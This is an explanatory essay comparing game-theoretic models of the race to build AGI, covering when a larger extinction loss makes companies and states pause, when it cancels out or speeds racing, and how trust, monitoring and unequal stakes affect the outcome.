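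If the rival races, joining in raises the chance of a safe win from 18.2 to 42.5 percent. The total risk rises only from 12.3 to 15 percent, because the rival would probably have won anyway. The gain is 0.243 and the added risk, Δp, is 0.027, so a state will hold back only if the loss from extinction, C, exceeds about 8.9. The gain is slightly larger than before, but the bigger change is in Δp, which is less than a quarter as large.

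The thresholds vary considerably with the model's other numbers. Their formulas give the following values for equal states:

| Assumption | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing pays against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15%) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Luck matters more (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Luck matters less (σ = 0.05) | 2.2 | 53 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
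| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The 15 percent risk is the paper's interpretation of surveys of AI researchers, and it covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. The paper puts the typical estimate for extinction alone at around 5 percent. Lowering the risk to 5 percent makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, but it makes it easier for one state to pause while the other races. The model assumes that a racing state gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes, so a less dangerous race also gives the racer a smaller advantage.

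When luck matters less, a pausing state is less likely to beat a racing one, and at σ = 0.05 its chance of winning falls to about 5 percent. Because the racer almost always wins, the total risk is only slightly higher if the other state races too. A state would therefore pause alone only if it considered the catastrophe at least 53 times as bad as a safe win is good.

C equals D/V only if a safe loss, which has zero utility in the model when W = 1, is as good as a world without AGI. In that case, the thresholds for D are 1.6V and 8.9V. If a safe loss is instead as bad as winning is good, the thresholds are about 4.2V and 18.7V. If extinction is hundreds of times as bad as winning is good, the baseline model predicts a pause under either assumption.

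An unequal race is easier to predict than an equal one, but not always easier to stop. Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. According to the formulas, this stronger state will pause whatever the other does once C exceeds about 1. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Between these values, the situation is Subversion, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause therefore requires a larger C than in an equal race, where 1.6 is enough. Above 3.7, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, whereas equal states could still end up racing until C reached 8.9.

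Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be moving towards these thresholds because concern about uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This evidence shows that the worry has spread, but it does not measure the ratio on which the model depends, which is how bad a government considers a catastrophe compared with how much it wants to win. A government that becomes convinced of AI's power may come to see a catastrophe as worse and also want more to win.

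### When the rival races anyway

Other race-or-pause models reach a more pessimistic conclusion about large losses. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

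When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating increases a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs the cost c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Restraint is then stable if c is above 24. If acceleration brings a 10 percent chance of extinction, an expected loss of 24 means that extinction would leave a country 240 worse off.

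When the loss from extinction, c, is below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Above the threshold, the countries face a coordination problem, in which mutual restraint is stable and better for both. But mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c becomes, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers this loss whether or not it slows down, and slowing down can only leave it worse off.

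Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round, both earning returns from ordinary AI until one of them develops AGI. These returns can support restraint if a cautious pace is more profitable in the short run, or undermine it if acceleration is. A larger c makes cooperation easier here too, but it still doesn't affect a country's decision when the rival is certain to accelerate. The report therefore stresses ways for countries to verify each other's conduct.

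*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses an even simpler game. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side wins V at the other's expense, unless it loses control of the AI and everyone is doomed. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI can cause doom. The chance of doom is therefore the same whether one side builds or both do.

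If the rival pauses, a side that builds faces the same gamble as a lone decision-maker, so a mutual pause is stable when the probability of doom is above the acceptable risk p*. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The post's author uses such figures against the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence works only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash's main worry is that a country that holds back would be helpless if its rival secretly built a safe superintelligence. In the model, this doesn't affect whether a side would break a mutual pause, because the side that breaks it is not the one left behind.

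But Ash's worry matters a lot once a side expects its rival to build. Holding back then guarantees defeat if the rival's AI is safe and leaves the chance of doom unchanged. Building is therefore better for any finite loss from extinction, D, as long as doom is not certain.

These results follow from different assumptions about whether one side's restraint makes the world safer when the other side races. The table compares the models using a 15 percent risk from a single racer. For Roussel and colleagues' model, it also uses equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last row changes the LessWrong game so that each side's AI carries an independent 15 percent risk of killing everyone.

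| Model | Risk if one side races | Risk if both race | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing pays against a racer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 12.3% | 15% | 1.6V | 8.9V |
| LessWrong game | 15% | 15% | 5.7V | Never |
| LessWrong game, independent risks | 15% | 28% | 5.7V | 6.7V |

The mutual pause requires a smaller loss in the model by Roussel and colleagues than in the LessWrong game, because their pausing states still expect to share the prize, while in the LessWrong game a pause means that nobody gets it. The last column depends on whether a second racer adds risk. If it does, a large enough D makes a side hold back even against a rival that is certain to race, so mutual racing stops being stable. Otherwise, no finite D has this effect.

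Both works that assume a constant risk acknowledge this. Abraham and colleagues note that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In a reply to a commenter, the LessWrong post's author says that a pause could become the only equilibrium over a range of probabilities if the loser's AI could also cause doom. Which assumption is right depends partly on how the race ends. If the first superintelligence immediately prevents all others, only one system could kill everyone. If several labs run dangerous systems at the same time, each may add its own risk. A second racer could also make the first one less careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an effect that none of the race-or-pause models above includes.

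### How much trust a pause requires

Although mutual racing stays stable for every D in the LessWrong game, a larger D still makes a pause easier to reach. So far, each side has known what the other will do. Suppose instead that a side thinks its rival will pause with probability t. If the probability of doom is q, building improves its expected prize by (1 − q)V, whether the rival pauses or builds. But building adds to the risk of doom only if the rival pauses, so the expected Δp is t·q. Pausing is therefore better when

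t ≥ (1 − q)V / (qD)

With a 15 percent probability of doom and D at 5.7V, the side needs to be certain that its rival will pause. A 10 percent chance is enough if D is 57V, and a 1 percent chance is enough if D is 567V. The same reasoning applies to the model by Abraham and colleagues, where a country should hold back if the probability that the other will too is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In their example with a threshold of 24, a 10 percent chance is enough if the cost c is 240.

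A race can therefore continue even when extinction is extremely bad, but only if each side is almost sure that the other will not stop. Even weak evidence that the rival might hold back could be enough to end the race, so an agreement to pause need not be perfectly verifiable. This assumes that each side counts the whole loss and agrees that the danger is real. A leader who expects to die of old age without superintelligence may also value winning very highly, as one commenter on the LessWrong post observed, and this raises the trust needed for a pause.

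*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly conditional conclusion about the United States and China. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other, and finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. Adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create the conditions for cooperation.

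Tan argues that models such as the one by Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, when both sides can still choose restraint. In his own game, the race is already under way, and each player assumes its rival will accelerate. The probability t is then zero, and no finite loss is large enough to satisfy the condition for pausing.

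## When does a larger loss leave the race unchanged, or speed it up?

In Tan's preemption game, even a very large extinction loss can leave a competitor's decision unchanged or give the competitor a reason to hurry.

### How the loss cancels

The first of Tan's two players to deploy AGI is the leader, and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V in total. The follower gets a share S of this value and the leader keeps the rest. If the AGI is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

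Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. When a player compares leading with following, it subtracts one line from the other, and the loss disappears:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player prefers leading to following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), and D appears nowhere in that threshold. Tan also works out a second threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), above which leading has a positive expected payoff. This one does rise with D. He expects the winner of an AGI race to take nearly everything, so S is close to zero. With S = 0, I = 1 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are:

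| Extinction loss D | Leading beats following above | Leading is worth its expected cost above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | V = 1.25 | V = 1.25 |
| 10 | V = 1.25 | V = 3.75 |
| 100 | V = 1.25 | V = 26.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Inside it, a player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than in a world without AGI. If V is 10 and D is 100, for example, the expected payoff is −13 for leading and −20 for following, so each player hurries to lead. A larger D widens the region but doesn't change the lower threshold, where the players start to deploy. Sharing the prize raises that threshold, which doubles to 2.5 at S = 0.25 and grows without limit as S approaches one half.

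Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first survives, with a payoff of about zero. It strikes only if the gain from a successful first strike exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. This threshold rises with D, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters an attack.

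With S = 0, the nuclear formula is the same as the formula for the second AGI threshold. The two games differ only in what happens to a player who waits. Tan assumes that a country that waits survives, while an AGI developer that waits faces the same danger from its rival's system. If a nuclear power were certain that its enemy was about to attack, much of the loss from war would cancel out of the nuclear formula too.

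### What if both players wait?

Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither player deploys, which has a payoff of zero. With V at 10 and D at 100, zero is better than both −13 and −20, so a player who expected its rival to wait forever would wait too. Throughout the suicide region, leading is worth less than zero, so a lasting mutual pause would be stable, as in what Roussel and colleagues call Trust.

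Even a temporary pause matters, because waiting makes deployment safer in Tan's own model. He sets π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ measures how quickly that research reduces risk. Suppose λ is 0.1 per year, and 16 years of research have brought the risk of ruin down to 20 percent. Another seven years would halve it. A player who expects its rival to deploy in seven years has an expected payoff of −13 from leading now and about −10 from following later, so it prefers to follow. The expected losses no longer cancel, because deploying now adds 10 percentage points to the total risk.

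The table extends this example, which is not in Tan's paper, to other delays. It keeps V at 10 and ignores discounting.

| If the player waits, its rival deploys in | Risk by then | Waiting is better if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 19.8% | 4,200 |
| One year | 18.1% | 370 |
| Seven years | 9.9% | 70 |

D drops out completely only if the rival would deploy immediately. But according to the usual argument about preemption games, each player's wish to move just before the other shrinks any delay to zero.

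This argument has to start from a day when deploying would be worthwhile even if the rival never deployed. With D at 100, that day comes in about nine years, when research has cut the risk to 8 percent. With D at 1,000, it is 31 years away. For the race to begin today, each player must be confident that the other will reason backwards through all those years. The larger the loss, the longer this chain of reasoning becomes, and the more a player stands to gain if its rival does not follow it to the end.

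Tan's result is therefore most convincing at the very end of a race, the stage he says his thresholds describe. He accepts that a player would again weigh the full expected loss if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. Near the end, he expects monitoring to have the opposite effect, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

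Critics of a moratorium doubt that rivals would ever wait. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which responded to an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence by noting that the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese company, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment shortly after the call. This is evidence that Alibaba was racing while American companies were racing too, but it is little evidence of what China would do if the American companies stopped.

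Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that humanity survives, would not slow the race. He reasons that it would raise the players' estimates of D, which cancels out. But a disaster would probably also lower their estimates of π, which does affect when they deploy. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold would double from 1.25 to 2.5. A disaster might also persuade each player that the other was more willing to wait.

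### When one firm's stop can end the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm respond when its rival stops. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk, called the hazard, depends only on the leading firm's technology. If the firms are level and one stops, the hazard does not change unless the other stops too.

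To find out how far the race goes, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that is level with its rival and believes that the rival is about to stand still. A little more development would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but it might also destroy them. The firm carries on as long as

growth rate of profit from its own progress > hazard

If development raises profits at a rate of 20 percent a year, the firm continues until the hazard reaches 20 percent a year.

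While both firms are racing, a firm is wrong to believe that its rival will stand still, and this belief makes it overestimate its profits. Yet Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes beyond this point if the firms see each other's stops immediately. A firm left alone at that point would rather stop than continue, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, which would remove the hazard. In this case the marginal extinction risk Δp is positive, even though the rival's technology is just as dangerous.

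The limit can still allow a very dangerous race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete under the logit rule for shares of a growing prize, and the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and keeps rising. With the values they use for one graph, the race ends after between 1.9 and 3.5 years. By then, the chance that disaster has struck is between 44 and 78 percent. If each firm got half the prize whatever its technology, both would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

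### Counting survival as well as profit

These firms lose only their profits in a disaster. To make extinction worse for them, we can add a fixed amount to their payoffs for every year that the disaster has not happened. Fudenberg and Koh do not do this, but we can work out the effect from their stopping condition.

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year, and each further year of development would add 20 to its annual profits. The growth rate is 20 percent, so the firm continues until the hazard reaches 20 percent a year. If its owners also value survival at 900 a year, development still adds 20 but the firm has 1,000 a year to lose, so it stops when the hazard reaches 2 percent. If survival is worth 9,900 a year, it stops at 0.2 percent. The hazard rises as the technology advances, so a larger extinction loss makes the race end sooner.

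This step is valid only if the proof's assumptions still hold after the change. One is that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. Another is that this percentage gain falls relative to the hazard as a firm pulls ahead of a rival that has stopped. Both still hold if profit equals one function of the firm's own technology minus another function of its rival's, with diminishing returns to the firm's own progress.

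They can fail if progress multiplies profits instead of adding to them. In Fudenberg and Koh's exponential example, each step by the rival cuts a firm's profit by a fixed percentage. Once we add a value for survival, development raises a firm's payoff by a larger percentage if its rival stopped early, and that percentage keeps rising as profits outgrow the added amount. Such a firm might keep developing alone, so the proof no longer guarantees that the race ends at the lower hazard.

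A larger loss is also different from a higher risk. In the basic model, the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also discuss a version in which the technology remains dangerous afterwards, so that stopping only prevents the risk from growing further. A firm then stops when

growth rate of profit ≤ increase in hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and another year of development would add 1 percentage point to the annual hazard. If the hazard is already 5 percent, the firm stops once its profits would grow by less than 10 percent a year. If the hazard is already 15 percent, it continues until growth falls below 5 percent. The race lasts longer in the more dangerous world because firms there have less of a future to protect. But firms still stop sooner if they value survival more, since that lowers the left side of the stopping condition and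 leaves the right side unchanged.

### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay, rather than immediately. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the hazard continues. If the delay is long enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

In the paper's numerical example, disaster would strike after one year of racing on average. Progress raises a firm's own profits by 50 percent a year and reduces its rival's by 25 percent a year, and both firms discount the future at 10 percent. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, while racing forever is worth 1.2 times. Even so, endless racing remains an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If the news arrives faster than that, the race ends in finite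 time in every equilibrium. Each firm would still like the other to stop first, so the race may overshoot its limit, but the expected overshoot is smaller the sooner the news arrives.

An average delay of less than 15 years seems easy to achieve, so in this example distrust is the bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two years on average, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

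- If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

A modest improvement in monitoring could make a fragile pause impossible. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms can agree to stop together when it takes somewhat more than 28 months to learn whether the other has stopped. If they would learn sooner, each would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow is worthwhile only if the delay is below about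 seven months.

### Pausing without stopping for good

Real companies can resume work after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In this second model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed, or keep to the pace of safety research and face no risk.

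Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 42 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. By their formulas, the outcome depends on the hazard that firms face once they are ahead of safety:

| Annual hazard when ahead of safety | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Racing |
| 4% to 25% | Racing or a joint safe pace |
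| Above 25% | A joint safe pace, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leading firm slows until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. Slowing first earns the leader 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start.

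Above the upper limit, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never stops racing. While it is ahead, its own pace determines the hazard, so slowing down lowers the total risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that joint restraint would also be easier to achieve if firms counted some of the losses to society as well as their own profits, so here too a larger loss favours restraint.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard and the discount rate are both 10 percent, the formulas imply that firms can keep to a joint safe pace only if they discover each other's progress within about four years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten this delay by tracking models before their release.

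### Racing to prevent a worse AGI

The case for racing looks very different when a player thinks that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Let π_self be the probability that its own AGI would be safe, and π_rival the probability for its rival's. With S = 0, Tan's subtraction now leaves

Leader − Follower = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium. It is the extinction loss multiplied by the amount by which the player thinks it would lower the risk by going first. The player prefers leading when V exceeds (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and I is again 1, the threshold falls as D rises:

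| Extinction loss D | Leading beats following above |
|---|---|
| 0 | V = 1.25 |
| 5 | V = 0.63 |
| 10 | V = 0 |
| 100 | V = −11.25 |

At D = 10, the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy even for a worthless prize. At D = 100, it would deploy even if owning a safe AGI had a value of −11 to it. In this case, the more a player fears extinction, the more willing it is to build the technology that might cause it.

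As before, the formula takes for granted that the rival will deploy. If the rival might hold back, a player who leads could be adding a 20 percent risk to a world that would otherwise have had none. Leading lowers the total risk only if

chance that the rival deploys > (1 − π_self)/(1 − π_rival)

If the player's own AGI carries a 20 percent risk and its rival's carries 30 percent, the player must be at least two-thirds sure that the rival will deploy. If the risks were 2 percent and 20 percent, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. A company that considers itself only slightly safer than its rivals needs to be almost certain that one of them will build AGI before it can claim to be racing for safety.

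Rushing can also erase a safety advantage. At the earlier rate of research, deploying four years early would raise a player's risk from 20 to 30 percent, no lower than that of the rival it hoped to beat.

### Can both rivals be right?

Two companies might each believe that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 70 percent. At least one of them is wrong about which is safer. If their systems are equally dangerous, each thinks it is cutting the risk by 10 percentage points when it is not changing it at all. With D at 10, both would still deploy as soon as they could, even for a tiny prize.

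Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016. When several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose five companies independently judge whether AGI is safe enough to deploy, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent.

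The saviour premium can lead a company to race even without this kind of optimism. The company may correctly judge its own AGI to be dangerous but think its rival's would be worse. Comparing estimates with rivals could help in both cases, although competitors have reasons not to share what they know.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If nobody could stop such a developer, it would be better for a more careful one to win. But the paper also points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A company's confidence in its own methods is therefore weak evidence that it is the careful one.

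Even a company that really is safer can raise the total risk if its racing makes others less careful. Suppose that its rival would build AGI with a 30 percent risk if left alone. If the company joins the race, it has a 60 percent chance of winning and would build AGI with a 20 percent risk. If the rival's risk stays at 30 percent, the total risk falls to 24 percent. But if competition leads both to cut corners, adding more than 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the total rises above the original 30 percent.

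*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for a related effect. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment can't show how much an AI company would compromise on safety, since no participant faced a real catastrophe. But it suggests that a company should not treat π_rival as fixed when deciding whether to race.

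### What the leaders of AI companies have said

Tan gives three examples of leaders who justify racing this way. By his account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI described American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

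Only Musk's argument closely fits Tan's formula. Altman's argument is about who would control a working AGI, so it affects the value of winning rather than the risk of extinction. Amodei suggests that a leading company could make its rivals safer, which would raise π_rival. If that worked, racing could lower the total risk even when a rival won, but having safer rivals would also shrink the saviour premium.

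In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer this and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach.

Hassabis's answer suggests that he would not try to exploit a pause by his rivals, so for him the difficulty is coordination. Amodei's answer is harder to interpret, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but would still break the pause if it could. Neither remark commits a company to anything, and a leader who hoped to gain from a rival's pause might say the same.

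In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 people had already signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

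These statements weaken the assumption that a rival will deploy whatever happens, at least among American companies. A company that believes them should think its rivals more likely to hold back, and so has less reason to race for the sake of safety. If it suspects that a rival is using the call to catch up in secret, or that a Chinese competitor will carry on regardless, the saviour premium remains, and a greater fear of extinction will still push it to go faster.

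## Do the competitors bear the whole loss?

The extinction loss D in a competitor's payoff is that competitor's own loss, which can be much smaller than humanity's. Shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, so the company loses no more from extinction than from bankruptcy.

Suppose a company's existing business is worth $1 trillion and safe AGI would add $3 trillion. Its acceptable risk p* is then 75 percent. Applying Jones's value per life to everyone alive gave a loss to humanity of $80 quadrillion. Even if safe AGI were worth $30 trillion to the world, ten times what the company gains, p* for humanity would be about one in 2,700. If extinction were ten times worse for humanity, the company would still accept a 75 percent risk, because none of the additional loss would fall on its shareholders.

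### Companies, their leaders and governments

Companies have reasons to prevent accidents that their customers would notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage investment in this kind of safety, which is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that AI companies neglect research into unlikely but catastrophic failures, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

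The people who run these companies would lose their lives as well as their investments. A leader with 20 years left to live, who expects safe AGI to add another 20, would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction if they cared only about their own lifespan. With 60 years left, the limit would be 25 percent. The leader would gain the extra years whoever built the AGI, so this gives them a reason to want it soon but not to build it first. They would weigh everyone else's death only as much as they care about other people.

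If the American government counted the deaths of all its citizens but no one else's, it would leave out about 96 percent of humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Officials who take extinction seriously might still accept that risk if they expect the rival to build AGI anyway, because holding back might then remove little of the danger.

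Even a ruler who cares only about himself has something to lose. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star under his rule. According to Speer, this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue an atomic bomb.

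### Labs that count only their own stake

Gan's model shows what can happen when nobody in the race counts humanity's loss. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that devotes a smaller share of its computing power to making AI more capable arrives later, but safety research then has more time to make each later stage less dangerous. A lab's payoff is

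e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + pV)

Here H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, and e^(−H) is the probability of no catastrophe. T is the month the lab completes the takeoff, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. B is the value of the lab's existing business, and p is its chance of winning the prize V. A catastrophe reduces every lab's payoff to zero, and the formula does not include losses to anyone else.

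For two reasons, the labs go faster than they would under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. Second, a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' payoffs but considers only the danger to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
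|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab still ignores the danger to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes, along with the number of labs, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chooses the size of the prize, assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the value of a head start to produce that pace. Only the figures in the lower three rows are results of the model, and they also depend on his assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

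The common rule would also be hard to impose, because it nearly stops capability research and delays AGI by more than four years. If the rule could delay AGI by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

The contest's share of the reduction in risk depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If each lab first counts all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two forces strengthen each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

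Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the reduction, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contest is therefore the larger cause on average in the more dangerous scenario, but not in the safer one. The method stops working if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality would then push the labs beyond the assumed research share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than these estimates because it applies to a world in which a full-speed takeoff is already happening.

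### What would change if the labs counted more?

Gan's labs stop slowing down when another month's delay by all three would still reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Under the common rule, they continue until another month's delay reduces it by only 0.0025, 33 times less. We can use this ratio to estimate how much more the labs would have to care about survival, although Gan does not make this calculation.

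If each lab added a fixed value for humanity's survival to its payoff, it would have more to lose but gain no more from speed. A lab whose total loss was 33 times its own financial stake would choose the pace of the common rule without being forced to. For a lab with a $1 trillion business and a one-in-three chance of a $3 trillion prize, that loss would be about $55 trillion after discounting, less than a thousandth of the $80 quadrillion loss to humanity. In this model, the race is dangerous because the labs leave out almost all of the loss, but they would slow down even if they counted only a small part of it.

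All three labs would have to cut their research, however. If a single lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from a rule that binds all three.

The common rule also leaves out humanity's loss, since it maximises the labs' combined payoff. Only the labs' impatience keeps it from slowing AGI further. A regulator who counted everyone's lives might choose a slower pace, unless the public benefits of earlier AGI outweighed the added safety.

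*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. A first-mover advantage can lead competing firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But they may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves.

### When one competitor has less to lose

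A careful company may face a rival that would lose much less from a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, each competitor decides how far to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if they are looser than some unknown level, they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any competitor chooses.

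A competitor that is more careful than its least careful rival reduces its own chance of winning and makes no one safer, so in equilibrium all competitors choose the same level of restriction. The level they can sustain depends only on the most reckless competitor, the one whose prize is largest relative to its loss.

Suppose that two competitors follow the ratio rule with μ = 1, that the risk rises exponentially, and that losing safely is as good as no AGI. If both have a loss of 100V, the safest equilibrium has a 0.25 percent chance of catastrophe. If one is a company with a loss of only V/3, the chance rises to 26 percent, and it would stay there even if the other competitor's loss were a million times V. In the earlier example, by contrast, everyone's effort added to the risk, so one worried competitor could make the race safer by holding back.

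Increasing every competitor's loss may not be enough either. In Polborn's model, it is always an equilibrium for all competitors to abandon all restrictions, because once one has done so, no rival can reduce the danger alone. This can be the only equilibrium if a small advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

### How the number of companies matters

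Polborn finds that two competitors usually create the most danger when the prize is small relative to the loss, because with more competitors, slightly looser restrictions are less likely to change who wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a model where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more companies increases the share devoted to speed, which makes doom more likely if AGI arrives.

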